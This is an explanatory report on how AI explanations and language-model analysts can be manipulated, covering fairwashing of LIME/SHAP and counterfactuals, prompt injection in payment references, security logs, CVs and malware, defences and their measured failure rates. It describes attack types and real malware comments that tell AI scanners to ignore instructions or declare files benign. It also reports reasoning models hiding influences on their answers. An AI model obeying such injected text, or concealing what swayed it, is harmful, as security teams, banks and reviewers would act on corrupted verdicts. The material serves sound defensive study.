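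An auditor could catch these models much more simply by tabulating their decisions by group. On COMPAS, the biased model labels every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so a table of decisions by race would show the bias at once, without any explanation method. Real discrimination would be less obvious, and tabulation would need more records and more care, but it does not depend on artificial queries.

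An owner who controls the outputs can also interfere with that check. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes small shuffles in a model's output rankings that push standard fairness measures towards a desired value and distort SHAP's attributions for protected features. An auditor therefore needs the decisions customers actually received, preferably from a source other than the owner. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing can succeed even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model.

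### Making artificial records harder to detect

Scaffolding relies on telling real records from artificial ones, so one defence is to make the artificial ones more realistic. Baniecki and Biecek describe methods that change SHAP to sample from the neighbourhood of the real record, let the auditor limit the records that LIME may generate, or use a separate model to generate plausible ones. Another defence leaves the sampling unchanged but discards artificial records that look abnormal before calculating the explanation. All of these helped against scaffolding in the experiments their survey covers. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against explanations falsified through training data or backdoors.

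Realistic sampling requires the auditor to know what real records look like, and the owner often holds the best data on that. Even unlimited data would not always be enough. Suppose two features, A and B, are equal in every real record. A model that returns A and a model that returns B then give identical scores to every real customer. An auditor who samples only realistic records cannot tell which feature the model uses, and if the auditor samples other records, a detector can spot the queries.

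The same ambiguity lets an owner falsify gradients without using a detector. In the example, the gradient gives all the credit to A in one model and to B in the other. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if real data lie on a smooth surface within the space of possible inputs, a model's gradients in directions off that surface can take any value without affecting its output on real data. An owner can therefore retrain a model to produce the gradients an auditor would like to see.

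In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried combining LIME and SHAP because LIME fails late but suddenly, while SHAP fails early but gradually. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results as Slack and colleagues. Their method, also called SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. It identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which that share fell gradually.

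This is weak evidence of security, because the detectors in the experiment were designed to spot LIME's or SHAP's records. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a detector for SHLIME, as an owner who knew about the method would. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values also has a drawback, because if an attack drives race's LIME value to zero, its combined value is zero whatever SHAP found.

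### Audits without new queries

Many auditors cannot query the model. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra queries to explain one prediction and LIME about 5,000, and a company may refuse them or charge for them. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 74 of the AI Act gives regulators access to testing data and outputs, but does not always let them test a model on new inputs.

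The usual workaround is to train a second model, called a mimic, on the first model's past decisions and explain the mimic instead. Rawal and colleagues tested this by repeating an audit that the news organisation The Markup had done of Amazon's product rankings. Their five mimics predicted the rankings with similar accuracy (69% to 72%), but SHAP's list of important features depended on the mimic. A company unhappy with an audit could therefore produce a similarly accurate mimic with a more flattering explanation.

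Their own method, Rule of Thumb, works directly from past decisions. It approximates the model's output as

F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

where G is a starting value, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the contribution of feature j's value, and F turns the sum into a probability. While fitting these contributions, the software repeatedly hides a random subset of the features, so each one has to be informative whichever others are present. The method creates no artificial records, which leaves a detector with nothing to detect.

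Rawal and colleagues then reran the scaffolding attack in ten experiments on credit and criminal justice data. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of explanations. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% in six of them. The test favoured Rule of Thumb because the hidden models based their decisions on the sensitive feature, which made it an excellent predictor of those decisions.

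The method measures how well a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. If a lender's model uses postcode, and postcode is closely related to race, the method may rate race as important even though the model never sees it. An auditor looking for unequal outcomes might find that useful, but it would be misleading about how the model works.

A correct explanation can also be judged wrong. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset to remove the correlation between age and the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME assigned age some importance, and Rule of Thumb assigned it almost none. Rawal and colleagues count Rule of Thumb's result as a success because they wanted to learn about diabetes. For an auditor of the model, SHAP and LIME may have been right, since a model can respond to a feature that carries no useful information.

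### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a change to a rejected applicant's record that would have led to acceptance, such as an income €3,000 higher. Software finds it by searching for the record closest to the applicant's own that the model would accept. It minimises λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′), where x is the applicant's record, x′ the suggested one, f the probability of acceptance, d the distance between the records, and λ the weight given to acceptance.

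Common search methods move step by step towards a better solution and stop when no small step helps, so the result depends on where they start. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, exploited this by training a model together with a small secret change, δ. They aimed for ordinary accuracy and for suggestions that require equally large changes from a protected group and from everyone else, but much smaller changes from everyone else once the model's owner adds δ to their records.

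The table shows the average distance to the suggested record in the Communities and Crime data, for four search methods.

| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor comparing the first two columns would see little difference, except perhaps with DiCE. With the secret change, the steps suggested to the favoured group became 2.3 to 20.1 times smaller. The models' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

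The experiment shows that the trick is possible, but not how much a lender would gain from it, because the records describe communities rather than applicants and the size of each suggested change is measured as a distance, not in money. An auditor could make the trick harder by starting each search from several nearby points and keeping the suggestion that requires the smallest change. Baniecki and Biecek also cite methods that look for suggestions that still work after small changes, but that property alone would not reveal a suggestion that requires less change.

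### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give fluent but wrong reasons for a score even without an attacker. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested language models as explainers of credit models. When the language models did not receive the credit model's feature attributions, their rankings of important features only partly matched the real ones. They tended to choose factors that are plausible for credit in general.

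One seemingly easy remedy is to give the language model the attributions. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Its scoring was accurate, with an AUC of 0.954. For each application, the software averaged the LIME and SHAP values and passed the four most important features, and whether each raised or lowered the risk, to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They prompted it to name at least three features and describe how they changed the risk.

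In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, Phi-2 described three of the four features as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. A loan officer would have read a coherent paragraph with most of its reasons reversed. Because this is a single documented case and Phi-2 is very small by current standards, it is weak evidence of how often a recent model would make the same mistake.

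Some of the problems arose before the language model wrote anything. LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important features but not reliably on their order. Income also raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This split may be correct, since a low income can raise risk and a high one lower it, but a stock sentence about income will be wrong for about half of the applicants. Pratama and Tseng conclude that the software should check each statement after the language model has written it. Comparing the stated direction with the attribution's sign would have caught all three errors, though not an error in the attribution itself.

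When a language model produces the score, its own account of its reasons might seem more trustworthy. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested such accounts from four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which estimated the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry from tables. They separately prompted the models to state whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then compared the answers with the effects that SHAP measured in the models' predictions.

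The models' average agreement with SHAP ranged from 29% to 57% when they also gave a rationale, and from 25% to 50% when they didn't. Guessing would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the names of the features, so that a word like "profit" suggested a positive effect regardless of how the model used the number. They propose replacing the names with neutral codes.

These models predicted poorly, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, and a model that scores cases almost at random has little consistent reasoning to explain. SHAP is also an imperfect reference. The result is best treated as a warning about small models given no examples.

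Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can also serve as explanations. To test them, researchers add a hint towards a particular answer to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and check whether a model influenced by the hint acknowledges it. Earlier tests by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall rate of 69.7% for a set of reasoning models when Claude Sonnet judged the answers, but 82.6% when a mixture of keyword matching and other language models judged the same answers. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The rates are therefore rough, although both methods ranked the models in much the same order.

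A model may also mention an influence in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found this in 55.4% of the cases it examined from open-weight reasoning models, and almost never found an influence mentioned only in the answer. In the payment example, if the thief's reference text swayed the analyst model, the bank may have a record of that in the model's reasoning, but the reviewer sees only the finished case note.

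## How does text inside the evidence mislead a language model?

A thief can mislead a fraud model only through the values in a record. A language model used as an analyst also reads sentences, and it can mistake one in a payment reference for an instruction from the bank or a decision that a reviewer has already made.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

An analyst model receives the bank's instructions, the payment details and the payer's reference as one sequence of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token.

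In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

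Software adds markers to the model's input sequence that show where each message starts and which role it comes from, such as the system's developer, the user, or a tool that fetches outside material. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's developer outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. A payment reference should arrive as tool output, which a model should take into account but never follow as instructions. Simpler systems paste the evidence into the user's message, so the markers wrongly identify it as coming from the user.

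An attacker cannot exactly forge the markers that show a model where each piece of text came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these markers are special tokens, and that software turns a typed imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any text by finding the last genuine marker before it, and a transformer with only two layers could do this. But in ordinary training conversations, users mostly write short requests and tools mostly return data, so a model can also identify the source from the style of the text and is not forced to rely on the marker.

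Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much style matters in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages with different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, the model's own reasoning was classified as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's.

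An attacker can mislead a model by imitating the style of its reasoning. In one test, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page telling a model to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one model, where it succeeded in 26%. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to 56–70%. In further tests, absurd arguments worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but putting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

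Edelman and colleagues tested newer models with fake user messages that copied both the style of a request and the look of the markers. They placed the messages in tool output and compared how often each model carried out the fake request with how often it carried out the same request from the real user. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the fake requests and 49.8% of the real ones. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the fake requests and 28.6% of the real ones. The most resistant of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8, still carried out 22.0% of the fake requests, compared with 34.8% of the real ones.

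The researchers did not escape the attacker's text, meaning that no software replaced the characters that made it look like a marker. A bank could easily add that step, which would remove part of the disguise but leave the writing style unchanged.

### Why security logs are a hard case

Security teams use language models to sort alerts and summarise logs. A web server's log records the address each visitor requested, the visitor's description of their browser, and often the data they sent. Other logs record attempted usernames and the domain names that machines looked up. Outsiders can choose all of this text, and the system stores it because the log is meant to show what intruders did.

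Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers need no extra step to get their text to a model that analyses logs. Logs record attacks automatically, so one request can carry both the attack and a message to the model. By contrast, someone who plants text in a web page has to wait for a model to visit the page.

Deleting the suspicious text is also harder for a security team than for the bank. The bank could limit payment references to a few plain words and lose little. If the security team did the same to the web addresses in its logs, it would lose the evidence of every attack that arrives through them.

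### Types of misleading text

The table describes six types in general terms. Attackers can combine them.

| Type | What the attacker writes | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | An order to drop the task or give a certain answer | The model follows the order |
| Claimed authority | A note that seems to come from an administrator or manager | The model defers to a supposed colleague |
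| Format imitation | Text that looks like the end of the evidence or a finished verdict | The model treats the verdict as settled |
| Provoked refusal | Material that the model's safety training makes it decline to process | The case gets no score or case note |
| Dilution | A large amount of harmless material | The suspicious part carries less weight |
| False evidence | A plausible lie about the case | The model reads the text correctly and draws a wrong conclusion |

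Direct commands and format imitation are clearly prompt injections, because they work only if the model mistakes evidence for an instruction or for part of its own system. Claimed authority usually combines an instruction with a lie about who wrote it. Refusals, dilution and false evidence need no instruction. Dilution needs room, so it is easier in a log or a CV than in a payment reference.

### The Watchtower experiment

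Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of text injected into security logs: direct commands, claims of authority, format imitation, and commands disguised as encoded data. The analyst model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The model's three tasks were to label a log entry, summarise it and recommend a response. The researchers tested every kind of text on every task under four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious. The malicious logs covered attacks such as SQL injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and the use of stolen passwords. In each malicious log, the researchers added the attacker's text to one randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to.

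An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign, so the success rate for labels is the suppression rate. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised taking no action or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model followed the injected instruction, left out the malicious activity, or concluded, contrary to the log, that the activity was benign.

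With no defence, the software listed the fields in the prompt. The "marked fields" defence put tags around each field and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. The "filter" defence did the same and also replaced phrases that looked like injections. The "constrained output" defence used marked fields without the filter and forced the answer into one of a few fixed forms.

Direct commands suppressed none of the labels under any defence. Commands disguised as encoded data failed in all 12 conditions. Claimed authority and format imitation succeeded much more often, as the table of success rates shows.

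| Defence | Labels, authority | Labels, format | Summaries, authority | Summaries, format | Advice, authority | Advice, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Marked fields and filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Marked fields and constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

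Pandey and Bhujang attribute the failure of direct commands to safety training, since the best-known wording is an obvious target for it. The task may also have contributed, because a model looking for signs of an attack has good reason to suspect a web request containing an order to ignore instructions.

The average attack success rate across all tasks and attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages understate both the strength of the attacks and the remaining risk, because half of the attack types hardly worked even without a defence. For claimed authority and format imitation alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. An attacker who knew which attack type suited each task would still have corrupted 33% of labels and 38% of summaries under constrained output.

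Adding defences also did not steadily reduce the attacks' success. Text claiming an administrator's authority suppressed 15% of labels when fields were marked, but 33% when the output was constrained as well. Each rate has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so the difference is probably real. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has fewer possible answers, its tendency to follow a supposed administrator leads it to choose "benign" more often. This is only a guess, and the fixed answers did include "suspicious" as a middle option.

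### Why summaries fare worse than labels

The model makes one choice when it labels a log, and a clear sign of an attack usually settles it. When it summarises the log, it has to decide what matters, what to leave out and how certain to sound, and injected text can influence each decision. In one example, the log contained an obvious SQL injection, and the injected text imitated the end of the logs and then gave a verdict. The model described the entry as routine application traffic.

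The attacker's test was also easier for summaries, because a summary that left out the attack counted as a success. This difference explains little of the gap. Also counting labels that the attack only made less severe would have raised each success rate for labels by at most eight percentage points.

Omissions are hard to detect automatically. With no defence, format imitation corrupted 96% of summaries, but the researchers counted none with an explicit benign label. A monitor that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries. Constrained output bans free text, which should in theory solve this, but the model can still choose a fixed summary with a false conclusion.

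The results come from one old, small model and logs that the researchers generated. Real logs are messier, with cut-off fields and software-specific formatting that could help or hinder an attack. The attacker also couldn't see the output and try again. The result tables cover only the malicious logs, so they don't show how often each defence raised a false alarm on harmless ones.

Old results may not apply to new models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that, with no defence in place, direct commands would suppress 92% of labels. The real figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. A current model could differ from gpt-4o-mini by just as much, in either direction.

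### Scores for answers, essays and job applications

Language models also score text in settings where the writer wants a high score. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV telling the model to approve it. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on such judges, and the figures in this part come from that survey.

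Some attacks contain no lie and no command. One study used a small model to find phrases as short as four words that raised the score of any text they were added to. The phrases also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5. Models that scored each text separately were easier to mislead than models that compared two texts, probably because in a comparison the phrase has to work whether its text comes first or second. Risk scores are usually assigned separately, as when a bank scores each payment, so they are the kind that is easier to manipulate.

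In another study, language models judging answers to problems accepted a single punctuation mark or only the opening words of a solution, in some cases at least 80% of the time. Al Masoud and colleagues trace this to the judges solving the problem themselves instead of evaluating the answer.

Direct commands worked better on judge models than on the Watchtower model. In a study of five judge models, simple commands were more effective than a more elaborate technique on every model. The attacks tested had average success rates of 50–68% against open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The 0% in the Watchtower experiment may therefore be due more to that task and model than to the use of direct commands.

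The clearest case of dilution involves PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed against it, but its average subscores rose from about 1.5 to more than 6.0 when researchers added a long, irrelevant ending to text that another model had optimised. The experiment shows that padding can help an attack get past a working defence, but not that padding is enough by itself.

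Attackers may be able to mislead a language-model judge without practising on it. Injected text that researchers optimised on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. This resembles attacking a stand-in for a bank's fraud model, but it seems to require less knowledge of the target, because one general-purpose model can stand in for another.

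The best defence in the survey was a committee of seven different models, which cut the attack success rate to 10–19% but requires paying for seven models to read each case. A cheaper measure is to test several versions of the judge's instructions, since the choice of template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Most of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings of attacks and defences are more useful than the exact rates.

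### Marking, filtering and training against attackers who adapt

The simplest defences try to show the model which text to trust or to remove dangerous text before the model reads it. David C recommends marking data as data because it makes attacks harder. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword a command. Developers can also train a model on example attacks so that it learns to ignore them.

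Training a model to resist one kind of misleading text can make it more vulnerable to another. In a small simulated training process, Edelman and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore text that merely sounded like a user made it more vulnerable to imitation markers. Imitation markers also still worked on the open model Qwen3.5-27B after they gave it similar training.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers make their defences look strong by testing them on fixed lists of old attacks. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. Their automated attacks used the result of each attempt to generate the next text. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

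The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attackers raised most of these rates above 90%. Two of the defences rely on wording. One marks trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. They had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an automated search raised the success rate to over 95% for both. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%.

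Separate detectors, which read the input and flag suspected injections, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary company procedures, such as a step staff had to complete before the user's request could go ahead. A detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of genuine office writing.

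Unlike a thief, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking the detectors, saw a confidence score after each attempt. A thief sees only whether a payment went through. But the human participants succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected subset. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these defences fail against a determined attacker, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail in a particular bank.

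### Detectors with a certified miss rate

An organisation using a detector that misses some attacks may want to know what share it misses. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a statistical limit on the share of attacks it lets through. The detector is a general-purpose language model that reads each input and answers "block" or "allow". The researchers control it by changing its written instructions.

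In the simpler of the two methods, software writes 20 versions of the instructions and tests each on attacks it did not use in writing them. For each version, it calculates an upper bound on the true miss rate, in case the version did well on the test by luck. It rejects every version whose bound exceeds the chosen limit, then picks the remaining version that allows the largest number of harmless inputs.

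For a version that misses none of m test attacks, the bound is

1 − β^(1/m)

where β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 100 test attacks and β = 0.10, the bound is 2.3%. Testing 20 versions gives luck 20 chances, so the software divides β by 20, and the bound rises to 5.2%. A perfect test result on 100 attacks therefore certifies only that the detector misses no more than about one attack in 19.

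The second method uses the test results to write better instructions, but limits the information the search gets from the test data so that the bound stays valid. The table shows its results on BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in outside material, with gpt-5.4-mini as the detector.

| Chosen limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
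| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

The detector stayed within each limit. Two ready-made detectors did far worse on the same data, even without an adaptive attacker. ProtectAI's missed 88% of the attacks, and Google's Model Armor missed 94%.

The detector also blocks harmless inputs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payment references, 100 of which contain an injection. At the strictest setting, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 but also block about 22,000 harmless payments. The real number could be much lower because payment references are shorter and simpler than the material in BIPIA, but a bank would have to measure it before sending every flagged payment to a reviewer.

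The certificate holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks, and an adaptive attacker changes the distribution on purpose. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge this and tested one kind of repeated attack separately. With up to 100 tries per attack, their strictest detector, this time using gpt-4o-mini, missed no more than 7%, whereas a detector with instructions optimised in the usual way missed 80%. The strictest detector also blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The test was milder than Nasr and colleagues' attacks, which they designed to beat each defence.

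Edelman and colleagues propose checking the model's internal activity instead. Software can always identify which text came from a tool, so a probe can raise an alarm when the model treats part of that text as the user's. Their probes separated clean text from fake user messages almost perfectly. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not normally have, and it detects only text that the model has attributed to the wrong source.

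### Injection rates in the latest models

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Attack success rates depend heavily on where the model is working and how many attempts the attacker gets. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

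Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero with two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions.

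Progress against injections has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

Some models are also much easier to mislead than others. In tests that Gray Swan paid for itself, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (December 2026). Open models were generally more vulnerable, which is a drawback for banks and security teams that run them on their own machines to keep case data private.

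A rate of 2% seems to conflict with Edelman and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 5 obeyed fake user messages about as often as real ones. Part of the difference arises because the tests used different attacks and counted different things. Edelman and colleagues adjusted for requests that the model would refuse from anyone. Those refusals can produce a low rate on a benchmark, because a model can decline to leak a password without working out who asked.

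Ye and colleagues draw the same distinction between recognising where text came from and recognising a familiar attack. The distinction matters for analyst models because a thief's request to describe a payment as routine doesn't look harmful. The published rates mostly concern attempts to steer agents into harmful actions, so a bank can't assume they apply to the accuracy of a case note.

### Why false evidence would remain

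A future model could perfectly follow the rule "treat fields as data" and still be misled by a payment reference. It would never obey a command in the reference or mistake one for a message from the bank. But it would still have to use the reference as evidence about the payment, because the bank included it for that purpose. If a thief wrote "Deposit for flat, agreed with branch", the model could follow its instructions exactly and conclude that the payment was probably a deposit on a flat.

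How much such a statement should count depends on who writes it. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of fraud = old odds × (share of thieves who write it ÷ share of honest payers who write it)

The €1,900 payment at noon had a risk score of 0.46. If that score is the probability of fraud, and 10% of honest people making similar payments mention a deposit, then the probability after reading the reference depends on what share of thieves have learned to mention one too.

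| Share of thieves who mention a deposit | Probability of fraud after reading it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.72 |

In the first row, the few thieves who use the line badly mislead even a model that reasons perfectly, and 0.08 is far below the bank's threshold for release. As more thieves copy them, the statement stops being useful evidence and then starts to count against honest customers who are paying a deposit. The bank can only estimate the current share from past cases, so thieves who switch to a new story have an advantage until the bank notices.

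The defences described so far do little about this. A filter doesn't flag the sentence, and neither does the probe, because the model has correctly attributed it to the payer. Telling the model to treat the field as unreliable should help, but if the model gives the field no weight, the bank also loses the honest explanations that might have saved a reviewer's time.

The bank can check a claimed agreement against the branch's records, which the payer can't write to. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making an analyst model cite the fields that support any benign verdict. Software could then send the case to a reviewer if the payer supplied all of those fields.

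Injection and false evidence are harder to tell apart in practice. The claimed authority texts in the Watchtower experiment combined an order to mark the log benign with a false claim, such as that an administrator had already approved the entry. Pandey and Bhujang think the claim changed how the model weighed the evidence. If so, part of the 68% suppression rate came from the false claim, and training the model to ignore orders would not remove that part. Rerunning the experiment with only the false claim would show how large that part is.

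## Are such attacks used in practice, and do they work?

Attackers have been writing text meant to mislead analyst models since at least January 2025. Finding such text in a malicious file shows only that someone tried to mislead a model. A test can show that the text misleads a particular model, but this changes a real decision only if nothing else in the pipeline catches the error. Researchers have reported many attempts and several tests, but very little evidence of changed decisions.

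### Malware that addresses the analyst model

Security teams often use software that extracts readable text from a suspicious file and passes it to a language model, which judges whether the file is malicious. FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, is an early example of malware written to mislead such a model. It starts with a two-line comment. The first line is a prompt injection, an instruction to any AI that it need not analyse the file. The second is false evidence, a claim that the script only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code that does so. Computers skip comments when they run a script, so these lines can only affect a reader.

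*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from Cisco's security research group Talos, found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts over the following 15 months. The scripts came from at least four attackers, and none was a version of FRUITSHELL. The copying shows that attackers think the two-line comment is worth including. It is little evidence of whether the comment works, because an attacker can rarely see what a model concluded and adding the text takes no effort.

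In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program that its author had named Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The program contained a misspelled order to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4.1, ignored the order when given the code and continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

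A year later, the attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a working program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired log-ins, full disks, memory failures and repeated errors, formatted to look like part of the software that feeds evidence to the AI model analyzing the program. The messages are apparently meant to make the model treat its session as broken and abandon the analysis.

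SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model. When it published its analysis, none of VirusTotal's static scanners (which examine a file without running it) had detected the program. This is not evidence that the messages work, because such scanners mostly look for known patterns in a file and are unlikely to be affected by text written for a language model.

Other attackers try to make the AI refuse to analyze their code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reported in June on spyware that began with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a simpler version, a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET found it in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. According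 to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy companies and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

GuardBreaker is stronger evidence of use than Skynet because it comes from a real attack. It shows that UAC-0099 expected an AI scanner, but not that the target had one or that the comment stopped the scanner from working. Even if the comment made a scanner refuse to respond, that wouldn't help the attackers if the system blocked everything the scanner hadn't cleared.

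Attackers also try to dilute malicious content with filler text. ESET cites a software package whose main file repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to exhaust the amount of text a model can read at once. Phishers have hidden a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel in their emails, in letters too small for a person to see. Luke Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security told IT Brew that he had counted a few dozen such emails in a week. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine a case where it would.

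A file in a public collection may never have been used in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) looked for 405 samples of AI-related malware on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, and found only 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name. The count covers samples with any link to AI, not just those with text aimed at analyst models, and the data end in June 2025, before most of the attempts described here.

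### Tests of the malware text

Fetterman's study covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families, including FRUITSHELL. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) gives the same figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording implies that the others did worse.

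The significance of the 35% figure for a security team depends on which models Talos tested, what instructions they had, and whether Talos counted a refusal as a success for the attacker. The figure is far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers achieved against most defences. This is unsurprising, because text inside finished malware cannot change in response to failure. It could still be enough for an attacker who sends the same file to hundreds of companies and needs only a few to let it in.

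Fetterman argues that this kind of text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. This is true of comments openly addressed to an AI, which are unusual in legitimate software, but less true of false evidence written like an ordinary programmer's note.

Cloudflare, an internet company that runs customers' scripts on its network, published a more detailed test. In March 2026 its security team found a proxy service's script containing thousands of lines, in several languages, that assured AI reviewers the code was harmless. The assurances did not hide the script, which the team noticed during routine analysis.

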